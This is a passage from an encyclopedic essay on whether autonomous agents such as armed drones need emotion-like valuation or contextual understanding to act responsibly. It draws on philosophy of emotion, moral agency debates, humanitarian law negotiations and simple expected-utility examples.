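# Whether autonomous agents need emotion-like valuation or contextual understanding to act responsibly

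## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Philosophers, neuroscientists, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a machine that acts on its own needs something like emotion, or a grasp of its wider situation, to act responsibly. Much of the argument concerns weapons. Suppose an armed drone is watching a supply road in a war and can strike without a person approving each attack. Its camera picks up a man with a rifle forty metres from the road. He may be a fighter waiting for a convoy, but he may also be a farmer guarding sheep, a village policeman, or a soldier holding the rifle over his head to surrender. Only the fighter is clearly a lawful target. Software could correctly label the scene "adult, rifle, near road" in all four cases, so the label is not enough to decide whether the drone may fire.

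To decide well, the drone would have to pick out the facts that separate these cases, such as the sheep or the raised arms. It would have to work out what a missile would do to anyone else nearby, and notice when its instructions do not fit the scene. It would also have to weigh the risk of killing a farmer heavily enough to look again or hold off. A good soldier would probably feel something too, perhaps dread or reluctance. It is an open question whether that feeling helps the soldier decide well, and whether a machine could decide well without it.

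### Which parts of an emotion a machine could have

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) divides the fear of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear into parts. The hiker judges the bear dangerous, her heart rate and blood pressure rise, she feels something unpleasant, her face changes, her attention fixes on the bear, and she tends to flee. Theorists have never agreed on which parts are essential. Some define emotions by how they feel, others by how they evaluate the world or by the motivation they supply, and each definition has counterexamples. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Aristotle already treated an emotion as a compound of motivation, pleasure or pain, evaluation and bodily change.

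Evaluation, which psychologists call appraisal, is the easiest part to give to a machine. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes theories in which emotions come from judging events against one's goals, norms and resources for coping. The psychologist Klaus Scherer proposed that people make a series of fast, repeated checks on whether an event is new, affects their goals, is within their control or breaks a norm. Richard Lazarus tied guilt to judging one's own act to be a moral failing. Such checks are defined without reference to feeling, and a program can compare an event with a goal or a norm, although it may do so badly.

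Bodily change is harder to reproduce in a machine. A drone has a battery level and a damage report, and engineers can add variables that rise and fall with events and alter the rest of the system. Whether these are an adequate substitute depends on what the body contributes in people. William James held that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes as they occur, so on his view a software variable would not be an emotion. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues that the body helps people make decisions through somatic markers, bodily signals learned from past outcomes that steer them towards or away from an option. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) leaves open whether valenced (pleasant or unpleasant) states could exist without any embodied component.

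The push towards action does not appear to need consciousness. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes it as a pull towards "more of this" or "less of this" that usually grows with the intensity of the state. This describes causes and effects of a kind that a machine can have.

Feeling is different, because it requires consciousness by definition. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) distinguishes two senses of "consciousness". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and access conscious if its contents are available to memory, reasoning and other mental systems. Philosophers illustrate the difference with an imagined "zombie", a functional duplicate of a human being that has access consciousness but no phenomenal consciousness. It would pull its hand from a hot stove and scream, but feel no pain. The example shows only that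 we can conceive of one kind of consciousness without the other. Williams allows that consciousness may have a functional explanation, in which case a system that copied the functions completely enough might also have feelings.

### Valuation, feeling and understanding

Emotion-like valuation is an internal state that marks options as good or bad and so changes what the agent attends to and chooses, whether or not the agent feels anything. Felt emotion is emotion that is consciously experienced. Research on artificial minds commonly separates the two. Williams defines "functional valenced states" by the role they play, "whether or not they are consciously experienced". According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the emotion-like states that researchers have found in language models likely have the computational structure of emotions without, as far as anyone can determine, the felt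 character.

Williams points out that valence is a passing state that comes in degrees and arises without anyone asking about it. It differs from a belief about value, so a stored statement that civilian deaths are bad does not amount to emotion-like valuation. It also differs from a belief about somebody's feelings, since an actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain. For the drone, valuation would mean that the sight of a child beside the man immediately changes its processing, e.g. by turning the camera towards the child and making a launch less likely. This notion is looser than Williams's own, since a strong preference that redirected attention would also qualify. More valuation is not always better. Williams remarks that nobody would want a system prone to something functionally like panic in military decision support, whether or not it felt the panic.

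Contextual understanding is the ability to tell which facts of a situation matter, what an act would lead to, and when a rule does not fit the case. An agent can have some of these abilities and lack others. Semler gives the example of a person who knows that causing pain counts against an act but struggles to read pain in a face. Semler also uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of what it takes to understand why something is wrong, which includes following another person's explanation, giving one's own, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. A drone with a fixed list of target features would be most likely to fail at the last of these.

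A system could have contextual understanding without emotion-like valuation, or the reverse. It might represent the scene on the road in detail but give no weight to the farmer's life. It might also value his life highly but mistake him for a fighter.

### Acting responsibly and being accountable

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about machines often switch between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* lists four: being a moral agent at all, having duties, being open to blame or praise for one's actions, and having the virtue of responsibility, as in "a responsible administrator". Acting responsibly is an exercise of the virtue and means choosing as a competent and conscientious person would. Being accountable means being an appropriate target of blame or punishment.

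Causing harm is also different from deserving blame for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused it, but he may not deserve blame. The drone can cause the farmer's death, and one can ask whether a conscientious soldier would have fired on the same information. Whether it makes sense to punish a drone is a separate question, so an argument that it doesn't make sense would not show that the drone chooses badly.

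This separation can be disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Herbert Fingarette's argument, made about psychopaths, that it makes sense to call someone responsible or irresponsible only if holding that person responsible could improve his conduct. By that standard, a drone could not act irresponsibly either. The standard of the conscientious person avoids this difficulty because it compares choices, regardless of the chooser's status. A machine might then act responsibly without being a moral agent, which is an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does.

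The same encyclopedia notes that people do not usually call a dutiful child responsible, because the child obeys rather than judging for himself what he ought to do. A drone that followed its instructions perfectly would arguably be like the child, and its conduct would be only as good as the instructions.

### Three claims of need

The claim that an agent "needs" emotion or understanding can mean at least three things. The constitutive claim is that the capacity in question is part of what moral judgement is, so an agent without it makes no moral judgements, however good its choices look. The performance claim is that no machine will perform well without the capacity. The legal claim is that the law requires it.

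These claims are independent of one another. If the constitutive claim is true, a drone might spare every farmer for years without ever having judged anything. Emotion might be no part of moral judgement and yet be the only workable way to sort through options in the seconds available. The law could require a human assessment even where a machine made fewer mistakes. The position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), has a chapter on the "IHL requirement for context-specific human assessments". IHL is international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. The requirement for human assessments is a legal claim about contextual understanding, and a proof that emotions are useless would not refute it.

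Anyone making such a claim also has to name a task. In the 2026 edition of the same paper, the ICRC notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. A system that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea needs to process few facts. The ICRC adds that the limits on where these weapons operate and what they target are loosening. Far more facts matter in a setting like that of the man beside the road.

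### The weapon and its rule

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. States have been negotiating over such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980, through a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The treaty's 2026 review conference extended the group's talks by two years. The group's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, and adds that a system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. The operator may therefore not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when and where, as Anews explained in a report on the conference.

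A lethal decision rule is the set of conditions, written or learned, under which a system may use deadly force. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz starts with the simplest form of such a rule, "in S do A", where S is a situation and A is an action. For the drone, S might be an armed adult within two hundred metres of the road, and A a missile launch. If A is wrong in S, the obvious repair is to have the robot check a list of forbidden actions before it acts. But the robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong. The designer can add inaction to the list and have the robot take the best remaining action, but this fails when every action is on the list. Falling back on the action with the highest utility helps only if the utility figures already reflect how morally bad each action is, and Scheutz doubts that anyone will have those figures in time.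 All these repairs also work only if the robot has recognised that somebody could come to harm.

The rule consists mostly of two legal duties. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, which protects civilians such as the farmer. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It matters even if the man is a fighter, for example when a family is sheltering in the house behind him. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of violations against civilians and against wounded, sick and surrendering combatants.

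### Whose capacity it has to be

The drone fires, but people choose its sensors, write or train its rule, and decide which road it watches and for how long. If a commander has good reason to think that only enemy troops use the road at night, the commander has already supplied much of the contextual understanding in giving the order, and the drone may need little of its own.

Delegates to the CCW talks have debated whether people may exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). Turkey, in a statement in a UN transcript, read the experts' text as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand, and as not requiring constant direct control.

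Scheutz argues for building moral competence into machines because the world is open and designers cannot foresee every situation. He gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up with a cat sitting on it, and the cat sprains an ankle leaping off. The cleaner may have every standard precaution built in, but none of them covers this case. The ICRC would instead limit the situations the machine faces. It wants states to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying commuters by the afternoon, but the ICRC reasons that objects that are military by nature are much less likely to have become civilian objects by the time of the strike.

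The disagreement depends largely on how much can change between the human decision and the strike. A commander can judge in advance only what she could foresee, and she could not foresee that a particular man would decide to surrender at the last moment. Felt emotion raises a similar problem. A commander may feel the full weight of an order when she gives it, but her feeling does not necessarily have the same effect as the hesitation of a soldier who has the man in his sights.

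Accountability is less contested because it stays with people under either arrangement. A Reuters report in ThePrint noted in March 2026 that the law of war places its obligations on states and individuals, not machines. In its statement *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban on weapons that target people, welcomed draft wording under which responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines.

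### What evidence can show

The performance claim is that no machine will do well without the capacity. A single machine that did well across the whole task without it would refute the claim. Repeated failures would not prove it, because the next design might succeed. Tests and field records are therefore the most direct evidence on performance, although it is seldom clear which missing capacity caused a failure in the field.

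Engineers can build robots with artificial guilt, an internal state that changes their behaviour. Comparing the robots with and without this state can show that it helps, but not that it is the only thing that would. The alternative may be a plain filter such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, software that blocks a lethal action unless it meets coded legal constraints. In language models, researchers can alter an internal state directly by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the network's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. If the model's choices change, the state has some causal influence on them, though this does not establish whether the model feels anything.

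The constitutive claim is mainly a matter for philosophical argument, because it concerns what should count as moral judgement, and a record of good or bad choices cannot settle that. Treaties and state practice bear on the legal claim, and the answer may change when the law does. Surveys of soldiers and the public measure what people believe and would accept. The results may influence what states agree to, but respondents could be wrong about what a machine needs.

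Studies of patients and psychopaths, which seem to be the strongest evidence for the performance claim, show what happens to real decisions when emotion is impaired. They apply to machines only on the further premise that a machine would have to reach good decisions the way humans do. A patient with brain damage has lost something the rest of his mind relied on, but a drone was never designed to rely on it. Semler warns against "conflating the common case with necessity", and notes that an agent can learn that someone is in pain by seeing it, by being told, or by knowing what pain looks like in the brain. Williams adds that nobody has settled which features of human valence are essential to it and which just happen to be present in humans.

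The premise may be defensible. Perhaps any agent with many options and little time, whatever it is made of, needs a quick way to mark a few of them as good or bad. But that argument would rest on the demands of the task, and it would support emotion-like valuation but not felt emotion.

Caution is also needed when a machine behaves as an emotional person would. When a soldier says he is afraid, his words are fairly good evidence of fear. But language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, and *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* raises the question of how to rule out that a system has no valenced states and has merely learned to respond as if it had them. An expression of remorse from such a system is weaker evidence of remorse than the same words from a person, unless researchers can show that something inside the system plays the role that remorse plays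 in people.

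## Philosophical arguments about whether moral judgement needs emotion

### Hume, Kant and what moves an agent

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether people make moral judgements with their feelings or with their reason. The question is difficult partly because a moral judgement seems to involve both belief and motivation. Someone who judges that it would be wrong to shoot the farmer believes something about the act and is normally also inclined not to shoot. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes such judgements as "where thought becomes practical". Most other beliefs, such as the belief that the road is forty metres away, move a person to act only when combined with something that person wants.

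Sentimentalists hold that moral judgements rest on feelings. David Hume, the most influential of them, argued that people who examine a wilful murder will find motives, actions and a death, but will not find its wickedness until they notice their own disapproval. He also argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act, whereas morality does, so morality cannot come from reason alone. If he was right, a drone could classify everything on the supply road correctly and still have nothing to make it spare the farmer, unless something in it functioned as a passion does in people.

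Moral judgement might not require a strong feeling. Hume thought that some passions are so calm that people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. Some of his successors don't require any feeling. Semler quotes Philip Pettit's summary of the contemporary Humean account of desire, in which a state counts as a desire because it combines with belief to produce action. A machine could have desires in that sense.

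Rationalists hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason and apply to any being that can reason, human or not. Immanuel Kant described a man so overcome by his own sorrows that he no longer feels sympathy for anyone, but who helps a person in need because it is his duty. Kant thought this act had clearer moral worth than help given out of sympathy. On this view, a lack of sympathy would not by itself prevent a machine from acting morally. But the agent must also recognise the moral law as its own and act because of it, and a drone running its manufacturer's program does not obviously do that. Kant also thought that human beings need some capacity for moral feeling to respond to duty. A rationalist can therefore deny that moral judgement in general requires emotion and still deny that drones make moral judgements.

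### The argument in premises

The sentimentalist case against moral machines is short:

1. Making a moral judgement requires emotion.
2. Machines lack emotion.
3. Therefore machines cannot make moral judgements.

The argument works only if "emotion" means the same thing in both premises. If it means felt emotion, the second premise is plausible for a drone, but Hume's calm passions are a reason to doubt the first. If it means emotion-like valuation, the first premise is easier to accept, but the second is false of any machine built to have it. The conclusion does not follow if the first premise is about emotion-like valuation and the second is about felt emotion, even though each premise is more plausible that way.

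The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh accepts both premises for current robots but looks for a way around the conclusion. Coeckelbergh (2009) argued that the performance of non-humans matters morally, not their "intentional state" (what is going on in their minds). A year later he applied a similar idea to emotion. He argued that robots lack consciousness, mental states and feelings, and that it is unclear how anyone could establish that a future robot had them. In his view, engineers could at most program robots to follow rules. He called such robots "psychopathic" and thought they would be dangerous, because people use emotions to distinguish morally different cases. He specifically did not want them in armies. He took from Martha Nussbaum the view that emotions are themselves a kind of judgement about what matters, so an agent without them would lack those judgements as well as feelings.

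His solution is to build what he calls quasi-moral robots, which learn to appear emotional and, through that, to appear fully moral. He does not think this is as bad as it sounds, because human morality relies on appearances too. People treat a colleague as a moral being without first examining his inner life.

This may be enough for a robot that looks after elderly people, since emotional communication is part of care and the patient responds to how the robot seems. It helps much less on the supply road, where the man with the rifle cannot see whether the drone looks sorry and would not benefit if he could. He needs the drone to distinguish him from a fighter and hold its fire. If appearing moral includes choosing well, then Coeckelbergh has allowed that a machine without emotion could choose well, and the problem with his psychopathic robots must be their fixed rules. If it doesn't include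 choosing well, a drone could appear convincingly remorseful and still be just as dangerous.

In *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, Gomila and Amengual (2012) distinguish between keeping a robot's behaviour within permissible limits, as in Ronald Arkin's design for controlling military robots, and enabling a robot to take part in moral interaction with others. They argue that only the second needs a motivational component, which would let the robot appraise events from its own standpoint and interact in terms of moral emotions. On this view, a drone with no emotions would lack moral autonomy but might still stay within the laws of war.

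### Which moral capacities need consciousness

Semler denies the first premise, understood as a claim about felt emotion. She argues that an entity without phenomenal consciousness could have each of four capacities that philosophers commonly expect of a moral agent.

The first is action. Some behaviour that we count as action is not conscious, as when drivers press the brake without being aware of it. Moral agency requires intentional action, which is more demanding. On the standard theory, behaviour is intentional when beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these has to feel like anything. A traveller who believes that Switzerland is a country acts on that belief when she packs her passport, but holding the belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher may want a marker for the whiteboard without any sensation of wanting. Some theories define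 desire by pleasure, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire.

The second capacity is having moral concepts, which for Semler takes more than using a word correctly. An agent with the concept of wrongness should at least be able to distinguish a moral norm from a mere convention, and should be able to apply the concept in sophisticated ways, as people do. She grants that some AI systems already use moral concepts accurately, but does not commit to saying that they possess them. Many concepts do not seem to require feeling. A person can know that sandpaper is rough without having touched it. Pain is a harder case because what it feels like is part of the concept, but people also think about others' pain from the outside. An agent with only this outside knowledge would still know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing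 pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do.

Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that an agent without moral emotions would not fully grasp what "morally wrong" means. As Semler reports his view, using the concept correctly involves mastering when certain emotions are warranted. Rodogno compares wrongness with the colour red. A blind woman with a device that told her the light frequency of everything she touched could draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks she would not grasp the links between colours and moods, such as calm or tiredness, because those links depend on how colours look. On this view, an agent without moral emotions would likewise miss part of what wrongness is.

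Semler answers that this standard is too demanding, because it is implausible that the blind woman has no concept of red at all. She can also learn that blue calms people and the neural explanation for it. She might even work out that red suggests anger because it is associated with fire and blood. Semler considers it an open empirical question whether a system without feelings could use "wrong" correctly.

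Her reply is persuasive about concepts, but the colour example is hard to extend to machines. The blind woman does well because she has a device that measures light, and no such device exists for wrongness. If sentimentalists are right, wrong acts all merit guilt or resentment, and there may be no simpler property they share that a sensor could detect. An engineer would then have to train the drone on the verdicts of people who have moral emotions. The drone might apply the concept reliably, but its verdicts would depend on those people's feelings and would be least trustworthy in cases unlike any they had judged. This suggests that somebody must have moral emotions, though not necessarily the drone.

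### Feeling the pull of a reason

The third capacity on Semler's list is responsiveness to moral reasons. She gives the example of Aleks, who can walk home by a quick route on which he will injure a bystander or by a slower one on which nobody gets hurt. To respond to moral reasons, Aleks must notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against the quick route, and let it change his decision. The last part requires that he would have chosen differently if the reasons had been different. Semler thinks a nonconscious agent could do all this. If it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps the stranger because of that belief and desire, it has acted for a moral reason.

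Carissa Véliz disagrees. In a 2021 paper that Semler discusses at length, she calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that because they are not sentient, they are neither autonomous nor responsive to reasons. In her view, a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of reasons as well as register them. When people consider an act, they imagine the pleasure or pain it would cause, and this is what moves them. She therefore defends the first premise as a claim about feeling in particular.

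Semler accepts much of this as a description of people. Empathy draws our attention to others, and without feelings we might be slow to recognise a moral situation and to act. But people also decide by cool reflection, sometimes against their feelings. Semler thinks that if we discovered someone had made many sensitive moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Semler also points out that most philosophers reject the view that people act only for their own pleasure. If a person can help someone simply because it is right, a feeling is not the only possible motive. A nonconscious agent might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

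Semler's agent has no feelings, but it does have desires, including a desire that other people be well off, which comes very close to emotion-like valuation. Her argument counts against Véliz, but it does not support the idea that an agent could be moral if nothing mattered to it even in the functional sense.

### Understanding and empathy

The fourth capacity is moral understanding, which Semler explains through Alison Hills's list of abilities. Véliz objects that an agent needs at least some acquaintance with pleasure and pain to act competently. It must have "a sense of what pleasure and pain are", though it need not have felt every kind of pain.

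Semler replies that moral understanding always reaches beyond one's own experience. People understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine being an octopus. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally. A person who has only been sad would annoy someone with depression by claiming to know what it is like, so any understanding she has of depression apparently does not come from her own sadness. Semler also cites Lidal Dror's argument, made about oppression, that what really matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly how it felt.

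These examples give Semler's claim only limited support, because everyone in them is conscious and has been in pain at some time. Véliz can reply that we understand the octopus because we know from our own case what suffering is, even if we don't know what the octopus's suffering is like. Semler admits that her claim that an entity could have moral understanding without consciousness is partly speculative, since no existing entity does. But she concludes that her opponents still have to explain what a little first-hand pain would add to the knowledge that pain is bad. It might help a person judge how bad a particular harm is, but a machine might learn that from what people say and what they will give up to avoid the harm.

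Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from real cases of impaired empathy. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people lack empathy but can deliberate and judge morally, so empathy is not necessary for moral agency. Elisa Aaltola replied in 2014 by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what another person is thinking or feeling, from affective empathy, the ability to share the feeling. In the research that Semler cites, psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while autistic people show the reverse pattern. Aaltola infers that moral agency needs affective rather than cognitive empathy.

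If Aaltola is right, a drone could model the farmer's fear in great detail and still lack the shared feeling that moral agency requires. But her argument depends on how we interpret psychopaths, and Semler offers two other interpretations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who understand morality and act badly anyway. Or they may fall short of moral agency because they are poor at governing themselves rationally, not because they lack shared feeling. On the second interpretation, a designer should worry about how well the drone controls and revises its own plans. Semler also points out that nobody has ever observed an agent with cognitive empathy and no affective empathy at all, so the human cases cannot show directly what such an agent would be like.

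She does not expect to convince everyone. Supporters of theories of responsibility that give emotions a central place, such as P. F. Strawson's, may take her argument as another reason to insist on emotion. That dispute is mostly about who is accountable, but part of it may be practical. Military robots will sometimes make mistakes, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* concludes that a useful one would have to interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately. A machine might do that by changing its behaviour, whether or not it felt hurt by the blame.

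Zárdai (2023) argues in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* that autonomous weapons are impermissible whether or not the second premise is true. If machines lack capacities very similar to ours, they cannot judge morally as we do and should not decide whom to kill. If engineers ever gave them those capacities, the machines would grasp what is valuable, and it would be unacceptably cruel to create them only to kill and be killed. Zárdai does not object that machines are deterministic, since he thinks an agent can be responsible even if it could not have done otherwise. He assumes that a machine with all the other capacities of a responsible agent would also be phenomenally conscious. Semler's argument, if it succeeds, undermines that assumption. A nonconscious moral agent might have no welfare to harm, in which case sending it to war would not be cruel to it.

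### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can turn morality into a code for a machine to follow. The second is that even if somebody could, and a drone chose correctly every time, there would still be something wrong with letting it kill. They argue that the drone would not be acting for the right reasons, because it would not be acting for any reasons.

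The argument depends on what it takes to treat a fact as a reason. On T. M. Scanlon's account, the agent must have something like a belief that the fact counts for or against an act. On Mark Schroeder's, the agent must find the fact salient when it thinks about the act. Purves and colleagues hold that artificial intelligence can do neither. They also reject the common assumption that an intelligent weapon would have beliefs and desires in some loose sense. Semler, by contrast, thinks an entity could have beliefs and desires without consciousness. She also objects that if the problem is that morality cannot be codified, then it lies in how engineers program machines, not in what machines feel.

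Purves and colleagues support the second objection with two imaginary soldiers fighting in a just war. One is a sociopath who never breaks the laws of war. He takes no pleasure in killing, but he never sees harm to others as a reason against an act. The other is a racist who kills only lawful targets but enlisted for the chance to kill people he hates. Many readers will be uneasy about sending either man to fight. Purves and colleagues think this unease is justified and also applies to a weapon that, like the sociopath, cannot be moved by moral reasons.

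One objection is that armies already contain some sociopaths. Purves and colleagues answer that foreseeing that a few will get through recruitment differs from adopting a policy of deploying large numbers of them. Another objection is that soldiers act on behalf of the state, so their private motives don't matter. But we care why a police officer acts, even when she is on duty, and if a state had an official policy of sending racist soldiers, it would be hard to dismiss their racism as a private matter.

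The comparison with the sociopath depends on a disputed view of psychopathy. Purves and colleagues suppose that psychopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons, but they acknowledge evidence that psychopaths recognise moral facts and are merely unmoved by them. If so, the sociopath knows these facts and fails to respond to them. A simple targeting program does not fail in this way, so it may be more like a landmine than an immoral person.

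Purves and colleagues consider landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, but a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose its victims, and would do so without the right reasons. The objection therefore applies only to the second mine, which seems wrong because that mine would spare civilians. Purves and colleagues accept that sparing civilians would be an improvement, and they treat their objection as one consideration that others can outweigh. They reason the same way about autonomous weapons in general. They do not call for an absolute ban, and they say the objection could lose its force in practice if the machines were significantly better morally than human soldiers, for example by making fewer mistakes.

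This concession makes the argument less decisive. If drones killed noticeably fewer farmers than soldiers did, the farmers would have good grounds for preferring drones, regardless of motive. It also matters which soldiers the drones are compared with. *Autonomous Machines* invites a comparison with a soldier who kills reluctantly and for good reasons, but *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) compares the weapon with real troops, who probably act for the right reasons but might not. A weapon that cannot act for any reason cannot act from hatred or revenge, and the article concludes that it is morally preferable in that respect. The racist soldier is therefore an awkward example for Purves and colleagues, because what disturbs us about him is a motive that no drone would have.

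MacIntosh (2017) doubts that robots raise a special problem. Commanders already delegate decisions to soldiers they do not directly control, some of whom are more morally discerning than others. MacIntosh argues that people have long dealt with such delegation in morality and law, and that what matters is whether a given robot is good enough for the job. This argument suits the question of whether a drone acts responsibly, because that question concerns the drone's choices. It does not fully answer the right-reasons argument, because even an undiscerning soldier could have understood what he was doing.

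Purves and Jenkins later took up that thought with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They argue that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life because they lack the relevant experience. In their view, combatants accept that enemy combatants may kill them, but only if those enemies are human. A fighter killed by a drone could complain of disrespect, even if the attack was accurate. The argument does not cover the farmer, who never accepted that anyone might kill him and who needs the drone to make fewer mistakes.

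### Weighing outcomes without feeling

A more modest claim is that an agent may not need feelings, but it cannot weigh outcomes unless something makes some of them count as better or worse. This claim is easy to test on a simplified version of the drone's problem.

Say that the drone puts the probability that the man is a fighter at 0.9 and the probability that he is a farmer at 0.1. It can fire or hold. Stopping a fighter is worth 10 units, killing a farmer costs *L* units, and if the drone holds, the value is 0 either way. (The law of war does not let an attacker trade lives against military gains this freely, but the example is only about what a calculation needs.)

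| | He is a fighter (0.9) | He is a farmer (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 10 | −*L* |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

An option's expected utility is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Holding has an expected utility of 0, and firing has one of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × *L*, or 9 − 0.1*L*, so the two are equal when *L* is 90. The drone fires if *L* is 50, because firing then scores 4, and holds if *L* is 200, because firing then scores −11.

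The two drones have the same facts, assign the same probabilities, and rank the outcomes in the same order, with killing the farmer last. They differ only in how much worse they rate that outcome. To settle the choice, an agent therefore needs weights for how bad each outcome is, in addition to the facts and a ranking. In this limited sense, Hume was right that reason needs something else to work with.

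Even a rule that forbids killing farmers implies a weight if the drone is ever to fire. The drone can never be completely certain who the man is, so a strict ban on any risk would stop it from ever firing. The designer could instead allow it to fire only when the probability that he is a fighter reaches 0.99. With a gain of 10 for stopping a fighter, that threshold amounts to setting *L* at 990, even if the designer never writes that number down.

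The weights a machine gives to outcomes do not have to be feelings. Della Foresta (2020) defends consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, as the most plausible basis for a machine's ethics, and a consequentialist machine could read its weights from a file. Gomila and Amengual describe a common approach, modelled on chess programs, in which a robot predicts the results of its possible actions and compares them using a "valuation algorithm". They see serious difficulties in this approach, but those difficulties do not come from the algorithm's lack of feeling.

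There are also technical reasons to distinguish a utility function from feelings. If we multiply every number in the table by 100, the drone makes exactly the same choices, so a utility of −20,000 in place of −200 means nothing by itself. A pain a hundred times worse, however, would be a very different pain. An agent can also have a utility function without containing any numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, an observer can describe it as maximising expected utility. This doesn't specify what produces those choices. A drone that followed a long enough list of situations and responses could fit the description, so it might have a utility function without even having emotion-like valuation.

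A soldier who dreads killing a farmer will look again before he fires, but the drone can calculate when to look again without feeling dread. Suppose that a second look would reveal for certain who the man is, but the delay takes 2 units off the score. The drone would then fire only at a fighter, so looking again scores 0.9 × 10 − 2, or 7. That is better than firing at once whenever *L* is above 20. Even the drone that sets *L* at 50, which would otherwise have fired, now looks again.

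Emotion might also let an agent regret the harm that a correct decision may still do. When Purves and colleagues discuss the sociopathic soldier, they recall Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarians may get the right answer to a terrible choice but treat it as obvious. A drone that fires with a score of 4 feels no regret about the one-in-ten chance that it has killed a farmer. Many people would think less of a soldier who was equally untroubled. Still, if he made the same choices before and after as a soldier who felt regret, his lack of regret would reflect on his character but would not have changed what happened to anyone on the road.

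A larger gap in the calculation is that it covers only what somebody put in the table. The drone could not choose a second look until that option was added. The table still has no column for a man who is surrendering and no row for warning him. Fear or pity may bring such things to a person's mind in time. A machine would need either a designer who foresaw them or emotion-like valuation to redirect its attention when a life was at stake, but none of the arguments above shows that it would have to feel anything.

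## Philosophical arguments about rules, context and understanding

### Whether anyone could write morality down as rules

The table in the drone's calculation had no column for a man who is surrendering. A designer could add one, along with columns for policemen, children and anyone else she thought of. Some philosophers think she could never finish, because they accept the anti-codifiability thesis, the view that no list of rules, however long, captures what a morally competent person knows.

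John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a code of rules was, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) quotes his claim, which he credits to Aristotle, that the best generalisations about how to behave "hold only for the most part". Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, goes further and holds that people judge each case on its own details and do not apply general principles at all. One of the main reasons for this view is that the same feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. Margaret Little adds that nobody can spell out, in any finite and helpful form, the context on which a feature's moral meaning depends.

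Suppose the drone is now protecting a foot patrol, and a person carrying a rifle walks towards the patrol. Fighters have recently attacked patrols in the area, so both the rifle and the approach seem to be reasons to fire. One more fact can confirm or reverse that judgement.

| Added fact | Who the person probably is | Should the drone fire? |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps to a ditch where the soldiers can't see him, and other armed men are waiting at the end of it | An ambusher | Yes |
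| He stays in the open and is driving forty goats | A herder | No |
| The rifle is nearly as long as the person carrying it | A child | No |
| He is one of a dozen men walking behind a body on a stretcher, some of them firing into the air | A mourner at a funeral | No |
| He is holding the rifle by the barrel above his head | A fighter surrendering | No |

The goats give the herder an innocent reason to carry a rifle, so the rifle is now only weak evidence that he is a threat. The surrendering fighter can hardly give himself up to the patrol without walking towards it in plain view, so his approach, which had seemed to favour firing, is now part of the evidence against it. Gunfire is normally a clear sign of an attack, but where mourners customarily shoot into the air, it helps to show that this is a funeral. A further fact could reverse any of these judgements again. An ambusher might drive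 goats in front of him, and a rule with an exception for goats would then need an exception to that exception.

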